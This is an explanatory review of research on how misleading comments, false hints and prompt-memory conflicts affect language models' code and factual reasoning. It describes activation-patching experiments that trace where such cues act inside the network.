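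More reasoning effort also made o3-mini more vulnerable to hints, although it made the model less vulnerable to comments. Lam and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can amplify confusion when a model starts from a contradiction. But the length of the reasoning can't fully explain the result, because DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B also wrote more than twice as much when they saw hints, and their scores barely fell. The models may differ in how they were trained to treat claims in the prompt, but the scores don't show that.

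Comments hurt all three reasoning models more than print statements of the same kind did. Extra words alone don't explain the difference, because they should have done about equal damage in either form, as they did to the 17 ordinary models when those answered at once. Lam's team concludes that the reasoning models treat comments as authoritative guidance about the code and mostly disregard printed text. This habit is sensible in ordinary programming, where comments are meant to explain the code and printed text usually isn't.

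QwQ-32B stayed accurate, but on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions, a false hint sent it into a loop of self-checking that ran past 32,000 tokens. Its longest answer on the unaltered programs was about 9,200 tokens. In one of the four cases, which Lam and colleagues examined closely, the model worked out the correct answer, −1, and then compared it with the hint, which pointed to 12. It questioned its own logic, traced the program again, and got the same result. It then tried to prove that 12 was right and failed. After that, it tried one possibility after another, invented explanations for the hint, and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

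The team calls this *reasoning collapse*. They counted hesitation words such as "wait" and "perhaps" through that answer and found that the running total grew with the square of the answer's length, so the words became steadily more frequent. They argue that the collapse is more than a low-level glitch, because the model kept its own result while also attempting to justify the hint. The collapse occurred on under 1% of questions, and the growth curve comes from a single answer. Token use rose on far more questions, and all three models used more tokens on average when they were given a false hint.

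Developers have released several generations of reasoning models since these three, but the 2026 findings described earlier mostly concern names. Names rarely state the code's result, so those findings don't show whether current models would resist the kind of hint that caused o3-mini to fail.

### Noticing a false premise without being asked

A model that sees a conflict could also report it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, measured how often models do this when they write code. They introduced a flaw into each of 600 short programming exercises in three different ways, which gave 1,800 flawed problems. In a third of these, they inserted misleading comments or false hints much like those in Lam's study. In the rest, they deleted something the model needed, such as a constant, an operator or an important part of the description. Only the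 insertions resemble a semantic conflict, because a deletion doesn't contradict anything.

The team gave each of 15 models the flawed problems twice, once on their own and once with an instruction to check for errors first, and counted how often the model reported the flaw.

| Model | All flaws, unprompted | All flaws, told to check | Inserted text only, unprompted | Inserted text only, told to check |
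|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 12% | 71% | 16% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 81% | 29% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 68% | 29% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 77% | 59% | 70% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the highest unprompted rate of the 15 models. (The paper's text once gives this rate as 43%, but in the results that figure belongs to DeepSeek-V3.) Being a reasoning model did not guarantee a high rate, since o4-mini is also one and had the lowest. The study appeared in August 2025 and doesn't cover later models.

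Li and colleagues conclude that models often have the ability to find such errors but don't use it until asked. Asking seems to have a much larger effect here than in Lam's test, where an instruction to ignore comments did almost nothing for models that answered at once. This may be because Li's models wrote full answers, typically hundreds of tokens long, which gave them room to examine the problem. GPT-4.1-mini's answers averaged 247 tokens on the original problems and 601 when it was told to check the flawed ones. An instruction to look for errors also directs a model to check a false comment rather than ignore it.

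The unprompted rates probably understate how often the models detected flaws, because they count only the flaws that were reported. A model that detected a false comment and wrote the right code without mentioning it would count as having missed the flaw. The rates after an instruction to check can overstate detection, because they cover only flawed problems. A model that reported a flaw in every problem, including the sound ones, would score 100%.

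## Where a misleading cue takes effect inside the network

Test scores show that a false comment can change a model's answer, but not how the word "odd" in a comment comes to affect the True or False that the model writes several lines later. In a third approach, researchers trace this effect by changing the network's internal state in one place at a time and checking whether the model's preference between two answers changes. Abdelsalam and colleagues did this with their 45 sets of short functions, in what they call the first controlled study of semantic conflicts at this level.

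### Matching the functions token for token

Each set has three versions, which makes 135 functions in total. Pairing each altered version with the version whose cue matches the code gives 90 pairs.

To compare internal states, the team needed the two versions in a pair to line up token by token. Models split text into tokens differently, so a replacement word might take one token in one model and two in another, which would shift everything after it by one place. The team therefore used only edits that kept the number of tokens the same in every model they tested, such as swapping "even" for "odd" or `0` for `1`. Each token after the edit then has the same position in both versions.

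They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. CodeLlama 7B specialises in code, and Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are general-purpose models. All four date from 2023 or 2024 and are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Their developers have published the weights, so researchers can read and overwrite the models' internal states. In the output-prediction task, the models answered without a chain of thought.

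| Model | Correct when cue and code agree | Correct with an altered cue | Correct with altered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

An answer is correct if it matches what the code returns. A conflict lowered the score by 39.7 points on average, and all eight drops were statistically significant.

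Altering the cue gives clearer evidence than altering the code. When only the comment or name changes, the code still returns the same value, so a model that was right before and wrong afterwards must have reacted to the cue. Altering the code changes the correct answer, so a model can also fail by overlooking the new digit. The number of answers that changed in each direction can be calculated from the reported effect sizes. With altered cues, Llama 3.1 went from right to wrong on 9 of the 45 functions and CodeLlama on 20, and neither went from wrong to right on any. With altered code, Mistral went from right to wrong on 24 functions and from wrong to right on 6. A model can improve in this way if it gives the same answer to both versions and that answer is correct only for the altered code.

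When the cue conflicted with the code, up to 49% of a model's answers matched the cue, and these often outnumbered the answers that matched the code's actual output. Some of the answers that matched the cue are probably ordinary mistakes. If a function can return only True or False, an arithmetic mistake produces the same wrong answer as trusting the comment. The models got between 11% and 27% of the functions wrong even when the cue and code agreed.

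The team's method of choosing functions also raised these rates. They kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered the agreeing version correctly and then gave the cue-consistent answer to the altered version. With 90 pairs and four models, there were 360 comparisons, so this rule guaranteed at least 90 cue-consistent errors, or 25%. The total net loss was 143 correct answers. The selection makes sense for experiments on internal states, which need pairs where the edit has an effect. However, it makes the significance tests look stronger than they are, and the scores can't be used to estimate how often a misleading comment would cause these models to make errors in ordinary code.

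### Layers and the residual stream

All four models are *transformers*, the standard design for language models. A transformer first converts each token into a *vector*, here a list of a few thousand numbers. It then processes these vectors in a series of *layers*, 28 in Qwen2.5 and 32 in the other three.

The model keeps a running vector at each token position, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it in two main steps. In the first, called *attention*, each position takes in information from earlier positions. In the second, the layer processes each position separately.

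After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to calculate a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. False is about 2.7 times as probable as True if its logit is 1 higher.

In the even/odd prompt, the word "odd" comes near the beginning and the answer comes at the end, so the word can affect the answer only if attention moves information about it to the final position. That could happen in one step or through tokens in between, such as the `0` in the code. Attention moves information only from earlier text to later text, so the model processes a comment above a function without any information from the code, and the comment can then change how the model processes the code.

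### Copying a state from one run into another

*Activation patching* means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. If it does, the model uses something in that state to produce its answer. The probes that Vasson and colleagues used on variable names can't show this, because they can detect information the model never uses.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the general procedure. For the version of the even/odd function whose code ends in `== 0`, it works like this:

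1. Run the model on the version with the comment "odd" and save the vector at every token and layer. This is the *source run*. Record the logits of True and False.
2. Run the model on the version with the comment "even" and record the same two logits. This is the *destination run*.
3. Run the "even" version again, but replace the vector at one token in one layer with the saved vector from the source run. Let the later layers continue as usual.
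4. Compare the logits of True and False with those from the first two runs.
5. Repeat this for each layer and for each token from the edited word onwards.

Patching tokens before the edit is pointless, because attention can't carry information about the edit back to them. When an edit changed several tokens in a row, Abdelsalam and colleagues patched them together. They also ran every comparison in reverse, copying states from the agreeing version into the conflicting one.

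The two prompts should be as alike as possible because a patch can show only the effect of what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Copying states between these prompts locates the parts of the network that deal with the landmark, but not the parts that recognise English, since those behave the same way in both runs. In the even/odd pair, both runs involve the same Python syntax and arithmetic, and only the comment's meaning differs.

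A patch to the residual stream is fairly coarse because, as *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025) explains, it carries over everything the network has accumulated at that position so far. A successful patch at layer 10 shows that the relevant information is present there, but not which earlier layers produced it.

### The recovery score

The *recovery score* measures how far a patch moves the model from its behaviour in the destination run towards its behaviour in the source run. It starts from a *margin*, the logit of the answer associated with the source minus the logit of the answer associated with the destination:

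```text
recovery = (patched margin − destination margin)
           / (source margin − destination margin)
```

Abdelsalam and colleagues give the denominator in their paper but leave the exact formula to their published code. The numerator above is the standard one, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also uses. A score of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a score of 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's margin.

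This example uses invented logits. For n = 4, the comment "odd" in the source prompt implies False, and the comment "even" in the destination prompt implies True, so the margin is the logit of False minus the logit of True.

| Run | Logit of False | Logit of True | Margin | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination, comment "even" | 11 | 14 | −3 | 0 |
| Source, comment "odd" | 13 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
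| Destination with one state copied from the source | 12 | 13 | −1 | 0.5 |

The patch raised the margin from −3 to −1, a change of 2. The full gap between the two unpatched runs is 4, so the recovery is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The model still prefers True after the patch, so a patch can recover half the gap without changing the answer.

The score can also go above 1 or below 0. If the patched margin in this example were 1.04, the recovery would be 4.04 / 4 = 1.01, meaning the patched margin was slightly higher than the source run's.

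Very small gaps cause a different problem, which is that a patch that hardly affects the model can have a high recovery. If the two unpatched margins were −3.00 and −2.95, a patch that raised the margin by only 0.10 would have a recovery of 2. To prevent this, Abdelsalam and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.1 logits and checked their results with other minimums. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) also applies a minimum gap, which removed 27 of 256 pairs in one of its tasks.

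Whether the score uses logits or probabilities also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that, in a test of factual recall, one token looked considerably more important when the effect was measured as a change in probability than as a difference between logits. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference because the same change in logits can correspond to a tiny or a very large change in probability, depending on the starting probability.

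### From the edited word to the last token

In the early layers of Qwen2.5, the even/odd pair produced high recovery at the edited word in the comment. In later layers, recovery was high at the `0` in the code, and in the final layers it was high at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

The `0` is an example of a *carrier token*, a token between the edited text and the answer whose internal state shifts the output when patched. Abdelsalam and colleagues counted a token as a carrier if its recovery reached at least 0.3. Across all models, pairs and directions, they found this pattern:

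| Place in the prompt | Layer with the highest recovery (median) | Highest recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Carrier tokens | about 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last token | about 23–26 | 1.00 |

The 90 pairs, four models and two directions make 720 combinations, which the team calls runs. The runs had 2,640 carriers in total. The median was one per run, but a minority of runs had many, which raised the average to 3.67. The pattern was similar when the team changed the threshold to 0.2 or 0.5.

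### An extra stage when the model writes a test

The team then repeated the experiment with unit tests, where conflicts between cue and code also lowered the share of assertions that matched the code. Each model wrote its own assertions. The team cut each one off just before the expected value, leaving a prompt that ended in something like `assert compute(4) ==`, and measured the model's preference between the value that fitted the cue and the value that fitted the code. They left out assertions for which the two values were the same.

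The text between the edit and the answer now included part of an assertion the model had written, and the team found carriers there too. Recovery for the edited text again peaked near layer 2. It peaked at layers 8–10 for carriers in the original prompt, at layers 11–13 for carriers in the assertion, and only at the final layer for the last token. Both groups of carriers had a median recovery of 0.54.

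This suggests that the model's own text can pass on the effect of a misleading comment. By the time the model reaches the expected value, its internal state at the words it has just written already reflects the conflict. But the carrier tokens in the assertion may not have a special role. They made up 4.6% of the available tokens there and 5.3% in the prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra stage may be the same process continuing over more text.

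### Results that the method nearly guarantees

The recoveries of 1.01 and 1.00 look like the strongest findings, but the experiment could hardly have produced anything else.

Before the first layer, the two versions of a prompt differ only at the edited tokens. If the edit is in one place, copying the vectors for those tokens turns the destination prompt into the source prompt, so recovery must be 1. By layer 2, attention can have moved only a little information to other tokens, so recovery will still be close to 1. The main exception would be a pair with two separate edits, since patching one leaves the other in place. The median can go slightly above 1 because the team took the highest score from all the layers.

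The same is true at the other end of the network. After the last layer, the model calculates its logits only from the vector at the final token, so copying that vector from the source run reproduces that run's logits exactly.

The same two stages appear in a task that involves no conflict. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) describes patching GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The model continues with "Mary", or with "John" if the second "John" is changed to "Mary". Recovery was high at the edited name in the early layers, then shifted to the last token around layers 7 and 8.

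The method doesn't guarantee when the information reaches the last token. In output prediction, almost all of it had arrived by layers 23–26, a few layers before the end. The method also doesn't guarantee that there will be any carriers. In Nanda's description of the shopping sentence, the information moves directly from the edited name to the last token. The carriers are therefore the informative part of Abdelsalam and colleagues' result. They show that some of the edit's influence is present at particular tokens partway through the network, usually only a few.

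### What the carriers might be doing

In the Qwen2.5 example, the `0` in the code carried the comment's effect. That token was the same in both versions, so its internal state could differ only because attention had brought in information about the comment. The comment may change how the model processes the code itself. For example, the word "odd" might lead the model to treat `n % 2 == 0` as a check for odd numbers.

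The earlier calculation of when to trust a name would not hold in that case, because it assumed independent errors.

The `0` may instead hold only a copy of the comment's meaning, which later passes to the last token. The recovery score would be high in both cases. Nanda similarly notes that patching the shopping sentence tracks where the information about the edited name goes, but that several different calculations could use that information along the way.

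The carriers' median recovery scores of 0.52 and 0.54 are also hard to interpret, because a score of about 0.5 can come from damage alone, as Nanda points out in *How to Think About Activation Patching*. For example, if the destination margin is −2 and the source margin is 2, a patch that removed the model's preference altogether would give a margin of 0 and a recovery of 2 / 4 = 0.5, without transferring anything about the source run's answer.

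Damage from the patch probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the copied states come from a nearly identical prompt, and Heimersheim and Nanda think such states tend to disrupt a model less than zeros do. They recommend looking at the logits of True and False separately. If copying the state at `0` raises the logit of False, the patch has probably transferred something about the source prompt's answer, but if it only lowers the logit of True, it may only have weakened the original answer.

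Another check would be to replace the copied state with a random one of similar size. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* uses such controls on Qwen2.5-7B in other tasks. If random states at the carriers also gave recoveries of about 0.5, there would be little reason to think those tokens pass on the comment's meaning.

The median of 0.52 also covers only tokens whose effect reached 0.3, each measured at its best layer, so most tokens between the edit and the answer had a much smaller effect.

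The number of carriers, on the other hand, may be too low, because the team patched one place at a time, which can miss tokens that work together. Suppose the model switches from True to False only if the states at two tokens have both changed. Patching either one alone would then do nothing, and neither would count as a carrier. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching a whole group of suspected components at once to confirm a result. Here, researchers could copy the states of all the carriers together and see whether the recovery approaches 1. If it stayed near 0.5, much of the information would have to travel by another route.

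### Why the location doesn't explain the outcome

Abdelsalam and colleagues found the same order of stages whether they had edited the cue (a comment or name) or the code. The patches trace the influence of whichever one was edited. It isn't surprising that the stages are roughly the same, since information from either source has to reach the last token to affect the answer. But if information from the code and the comment takes the same kind of route, the existence of that route can't explain why the model so often follows the comment instead of the code.

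A change to the code and a change to the comment can't always have the same carriers. In the even/odd function, the edited digit is the last token of the code. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so any carriers for that edit must be in the part of the prompt after the function. A change to the comment, by contrast, can have carriers inside the code. The carriers may therefore do somewhat different things in the two cases, even though the layer numbers are similar.

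The main results also combine runs in which the model followed the cue with runs in which it followed the code. The team chose in advance which two answers to compare, regardless of which one the model gave. Llama 3.1, for example, gave the correct answer for 29 of the 45 functions with altered cues. Patching those pairs still shows how the comment influenced the logits, even though the influence was too weak to change the answer.

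Comparing the two groups would reveal more. Llama 3.1 got 64% of the altered-cue functions right and Mistral got 33%, so there must be functions on which one model followed the comment and the other didn't. If carriers had a stronger effect or appeared in different layers when a model followed the comment, that would help explain the difference. If the carriers looked the same, the difference would need another explanation, perhaps how well each model had computed the code's result by then.

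For the same reason, the patching results don't favour either of the earlier explanations. The model would need a route from the comment to the answer whether it had learned in training to associate comments with behaviour or was using the comment to avoid tracing the code. Patching a trained model also can't show how training produced that route.

### Path patching and ablation

A normal patch affects everything after it in the network. If copying the state at "odd" changes the answer, the effect might have reached the last token directly, through the `0`, or both ways. *Path patching* separates these possibilities by letting the copied state affect only one chosen part of the network.

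Researchers could first let only the `0` receive the altered information about the comment, while every other part receives the original. They could then do the same for the last token. If the first patch gave high recovery and the second had no effect, the comment would be acting through the `0`. The opposite result would mean that the `0` wasn't an important part of the comment's route. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a third possibility, in which a component isn't on the main route but strengthens or weakens a signal that travels directly. Normal patching can't distinguish such a component from a true intermediate step.

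Path patching can also narrow down which parts of a layer are involved. Each layer's attention step has several *attention heads*, which move information between tokens separately. Researchers studying conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored facts have already examined individual heads, and *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* tries to reproduce and reconcile three of these studies. Abdelsalam and colleagues located tokens and layers but not heads, and they suggest path patching as a next step.

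*Ablation* tests whether a model depends on a component by removing that component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average. Suppose that removing one attention head made Mistral follow the code on functions with altered comments, without lowering its score when comment and code agreed. That would be much better evidence about why the model follows the comment than a high recovery score, because it would identify a component that changes whether the model follows the comment or the code.

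A negative result would be less clear, because a head could be important even if removing it seemed to do little. Other components sometimes take over when one stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Nobody appears to have published either test on these functions. The closest related evidence comes from *type prediction*, in which a model predicts whether a variable holds text, a number or something else. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* examines cases in which models predicted a type correctly until the code was edited in ways that didn't change what it did, such as renaming variables. *Activation steering*, which changes a model's internal state to push it towards a particular behaviour, restored correct predictions. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a reliable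 way to predict types, but that the edits often stopped them from using it.

If the same is true of misleading comments, a model that gives the answer a comment suggests may still be able to get the right answer from the code. DeepSeek-V3's results suggested this, since adding false comments made it fail on many programs it could otherwise solve. But predicting a type is often easier than working out a return value, and steering a model to the right answer doesn't show that it had already calculated that answer internally.

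The layer numbers may not apply to other models. *Atlas2x2*, which compares how Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B process dozens of programming concepts in Python and Rust, found that the location of the relevant parts of the network depended on the model. The four models that Abdelsalam and colleagues studied went through the same stages in the same order, which is some reason to expect that order in other models. But all four were similar in size, and they read short functions with a single clear conflict. A model that writes out its reasoning also produces hundreds of tokens between the comment and the answer, any of which could carry the comment's influence forward or record a result that contradicts the comment.

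## Conflicts between the prompt and what the model already knows

Patching can trace a comment's influence from the prompt to the answer, but a model also has information about a function from the vast amount of other code it was trained on. *Parametric knowledge* is information stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than given in the prompt. For example, a model uses parametric knowledge when it names Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight* without a document to consult.

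If the prompt includes a document that names another director, the document conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Context-faithfulness* is the degree to which a model answers from the prompt when the prompt contradicts this parametric knowledge. It helps when the document is more up to date than the model, but leads to wrong answers when the document is wrong.

*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two rates to measure how models respond to these conflicts. *Context recall* is how often answers match the supplied text, and *memory recall* is how often they match the model's stored knowledge. Dividing memory recall by the sum of the two gives the model's relative preference for memory. If 60 answers in 100 match the document, 20 match memory and 20 match neither, the preference is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. Like the label "cue-consistent", these rates don't measure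 whether the source was right.

### Three kinds of conflict

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, takes the usual division into three kinds from *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a 2024 survey by Rongwu Xu and colleagues:

- In a *context-memory conflict*, the prompt contradicts what the model has stored. A user might mention that a library function no longer exists, although the model learned to use it.
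- In an *inter-context conflict*, one part of the prompt contradicts another, as when two search results give different dates for the same event.
- In an *intra-memory conflict*, the stored knowledge is itself inconsistent, so the model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes.

Early results on the first kind seemed to disagree. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre et al., 2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one. By Jeripity Venkata's account, the models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2024) used fluent passages that argued for the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. Replacing one name leaves other details that still fit the original, which may make the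 false name less believable. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's experiments didn't vary passage quality.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin and colleagues identified attention heads that mainly retrieve stored facts, called *memory heads*, and others that mainly bring in information from the prompt, called *context heads*. Switching off some of these heads could change whether a model followed its stored facts or the prompt. Huang and colleagues studied the *feed-forward* step, the other main step in each layer. In Llama 3 8B, this step was more active in some middle and later layers for answers that contradicted the supplied text. Reducing its activity in those layers made those answers less likely.

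### Telling a model that a function is gone

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, extended this research from factual questions to code. Developers *deprecate* a function when they mark it as outdated, often before removing it. The team tested three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. Ask the model to solve a short Python exercise, and record which functions and operators (symbols such as `+`) its program uses.
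2. Ask again, but add a statement about one of them. The statement says either that Python no longer has the function, that it no longer has the operator, or that an identical function with `new_` in front of its name has replaced the old one.
3. Check whether the new program follows the statement.

Suppose the first program used `len`, which counts the items in a list. The second prompt might say that `len` no longer exists, or that `new_len` has replaced it. Some prompts presented this as a fact about Python or its latest version, and others asked the model to imagine a language like Python except for this change. A program counted as following a removal if it avoided the old function or operator, and as following a replacement if it used the new function and not the old one.

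| Statement in the prompt | 1B followed it | 3B followed it | 8B followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 5% | 16% | 17% |
| Function replaced | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Operator removed | 5% | 8% | 11% |

Even the largest model usually kept using the function it had used before. When the statement included a replacement, another 14% of the model's programs contained both the old function and the new one.

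Factual questions gave the opposite trend. When the prompt stated a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital, the 1B model repeated the false one 48% of the time, the 3B model 8% and the 8B model less than 1%. With false winners of Olympic events, which are much more obscure facts, the rates were 100%, 95% and 77%. So larger models followed the prompt less often on facts and more often in code. (The paper's conclusion says that larger models align more closely with parametric knowledge, but this describes only the factual results.)

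Bae and colleagues suggest that larger models resist false facts because they store more facts, and that they follow the statements about code because they are better at giving the prompt priority. The tasks also differ, because a model can follow a false statement about a capital by copying a word, but to follow a rule about `len` it has to apply the rule throughout a program and perhaps find another way to count. The need for another method can't explain everything, though, because the 1B model succeeded only 2% of the time when it just had to replace one name with another. It seems to have trouble applying any new rule while writing code.

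The two tasks also call for different responses. A model should usually reject a false claim about a country's capital, but a programmer who describes an unusual version of Python probably wants code that runs in it. If so, the larger models responded more sensibly than the smaller ones in both tasks.

Real software changes produce similar problems. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes that Python libraries had made since December 2023, too late for the tested models to have learned them. They described each change to 11 models and asked for a program that used the updated function. About 75% of the programs adopted the change at least partly, and 43% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised that share to 66%. Asking models to reason first or to check their own code raised the share that ran by about 11 points.

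As in Bae's code experiment, larger models adopted changes more often. But the overall rates are hard to compare, because 97 of the 270 changes introduced new functions, which don't contradict anything the models already knew. Old knowledge also seems to have been only part of the problem, since 42% of the failures to adopt a change were omissions and 16% were uses of the old function.

### Detecting a conflict and steering the answer

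Bae and colleagues also trained a probe on the residual stream at the first token the model wrote, to detect whether the answer relied on the prompt or on memory. When trained and tested on code, the probe was almost always right from the early or middle layers onwards. This may have been easy because the statements about removed functions all followed a few templates.

Bae and colleagues ran a harder test by training the probe on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and then using it on code. Guessing would give 50%. In the 8B model, accuracy reached 80.65% at one layer, the best of 32, and 73% at the next, but it stayed close to 50% outside a band of four layers. In the 3B model, one layer scored only 28%, so the pattern the probe had learned from facts tended to give the opposite answer in code. They conclude that models mostly represent conflicts differently in different subjects,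 and that a more general representation begins to appear in the largest of the three.

They then used activation steering to push answers towards one source. They calculated the average difference between internal states with and without a conflict, kept the part along the probe's direction, and added it to or subtracted it from the residual stream. They counted steering as successful if it switched the answer to the intended source when the model had not already been using that source.

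Steering the 8B model's code with the probe trained on factual questions succeeded in 25% of attempts to push it towards memory and 9% of attempts to push it towards the prompt, for an overall rate of 12.6%. The paper's abstract describes 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results list it as the plain success rate and give no baseline figure. The baseline matters because a random push of the same size might also have changed some programs.

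### When the prompt wins and when memory wins

All three Llama models are small. Jeripity Venkata tested larger and mostly newer models on 450 factual questions, mainly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. The study used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each subject had appeared in training.

The experiment compared three situations, which the paper calls *regimes*. In the first, the false sentence came before the question. In the second, the model answered the question first. The user then said a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model which source to trust. The table shows how often answers agreed with the false sentence.

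| Model | False sentence before the question | After its own answer, least-viewed third | After its own answer, most-viewed third | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

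When told to rely only on the document, all five models followed its false sentence essentially every time. The choice of instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study. Once a model had stated its own answer, its answers about popular subjects also became harder to override, although this trend was weak for Gemini. DeepSeek followed the document less often in that situation, but it didn't always keep its own answer instead, and about a quarter of its replies matched neither.

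These models seem to follow the prompt more than Bae's did, but many of the false sentences had little stored knowledge to compete with. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. When a model has little stored knowledge of who directed an obscure film, it is reasonable for it to use the only name in the prompt. The earlier break-even calculation, with stored knowledge in place of the code, would predict the difference between popular and obscure subjects.

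Instructions worked far better here than in Lam and colleagues' experiments, where telling models to ignore false comments barely helped those that answered immediately. Newer models may follow such instructions better. But the correct answer is also easier to reach here, because a model that rejects a false director can recall the right one, whereas a model that rejects a false comment still has to trace the program.

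### Familiar subjects in altered documents

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) studied a less direct effect of memory. They took 100 documents about well-known subjects, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles, and prepared 12 questions about each. They made ten altered versions of each document by replacing names, numbers and dates with invented ones. The sentences were otherwise unchanged, and each answer required the same steps. In one altered document, a country was liberated in 1938 and a council formed in 1949. Asked how many years separated the two events, a small model answered 9 instead of 11.

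All nine models tested did worse on the altered documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document. When the answers stayed the same, only three models showed a statistically significant drop on reasoning questions.

Few of the models' wrong answers on altered documents seem to come from recalling an answer instead of reading the document properly. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the right answers for the original documents. The invented names might have removed the trigger for recall, so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still about 2% to 3%.

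This is good evidence against one simple form of recall, with two qualifications. The measure covers only wrong answers on altered documents, so recall could still have raised scores on the originals, where a remembered answer would be correct. The prompt told every model to use only the document, and in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, a similar instruction made models follow the prompt almost always.

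Documents that mixed real and invented details were slightly harder for the models than fully invented ones. As the team replaced more of the details, six of the seven models' scores fell to a low point with 50% or 80% replaced, then rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Altered code with a familiar name is a similar mixture, but these differences are small, and the team doesn't treat them as proof of a cause.

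### Whether a name recalls a familiar program

A comment that contradicts the code below it is an inter-context conflict, because both are in the prompt. It differs from a conflict between two documents because the comment states the behaviour outright, while the model has to work out what the code does. Parametric knowledge may also favour one side. According to the *recall hypothesis*, a familiar name or description leads the model to retrieve the program that usually goes with it, so its memory supports the cue over the code. Alternatively, the model may simply trust text, accepting a comment's description of a function whether or not it has met that function before.

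Research on factual conflicts gives the recall hypothesis some support. Jeripity Venkata, citing earlier studies, reports that when two passages disagree, models tend to follow the one that matches their memory. Memory clearly has a strong effect in code as well, since the Llama models mostly kept using functions the prompt had ruled out. In renaming experiments, Le and colleagues also found signs that familiar names help some models recall memorised answers.

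Results from Abdelsalam and colleagues allow a more direct test, because they cover both altered cues and altered code. If a familiar description makes a model recall the usual program, altering the code should hurt performance more than altering the cue, since the original description can still trigger the memory. In output prediction, this was clearly true only of Llama 3.1, which lost twice as much with altered code as with an altered cue. When the models wrote tests, all four lost more with altered code (30 to 44 points) than with altered cues (19 to 32 points).

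These results fit the recall hypothesis but don't establish it, since a model may have overlooked the small edit to the code. The altered cues may also trigger recall, because "return whether n is odd" is about as familiar as "return whether n is even". And the function under test was called `compute`, so its name couldn't have triggered recall of any particular program.

The best evidence that models can be misled without recalling memorized code comes from Lam and colleagues' study, in which false hints misled o3-mini on many programs it could otherwise solve. Each hint was made up for one particular problem, so the model is unlikely to have memorized a program that gives the same wrong value. Recall therefore can't explain these errors the way simple trust in the text can.

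The results from *MemoReason* also suggest that recall is not the main cause. Remembered answers made up at most about 3% of errors, while in Abdelsalam's experiment up to 49% of all answers matched the misleading cue. The comparison is loose because the *MemoReason* prompt discouraged the use of memory and Abdelsalam's team chose functions that misled at least one model.

Some of the evidence fits both accounts. The name `even_odd_count` may have led GPT-3.5-turbo to recall a familiar exercise, but the model could also have written the same code from the meanings of the three words alone.

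### Separating recall from trust in text

An experiment could separate the two accounts by using a function name that means nothing in English. Researchers would take two copies of a small model and give one of them extra training on many programs in which `velmar(n)` returns 3n − 5. The other copy would get the same amount of training on a different invented name. Both would then predict the output of this function for n = 4:

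```python
def velmar(n):
    return 2 * n + 1
```

The code returns 9, while the rule from training gives 7. Half of the prompts would also include the comment "return three times n, minus 5".

| Model learned the rule for `velmar` | Comment states the rule | What an answer of 7 would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | An ordinary mistake |
| No | Yes | Trust in text |
| Yes | No | Recall |
| Yes | Yes | Either one, or both together |

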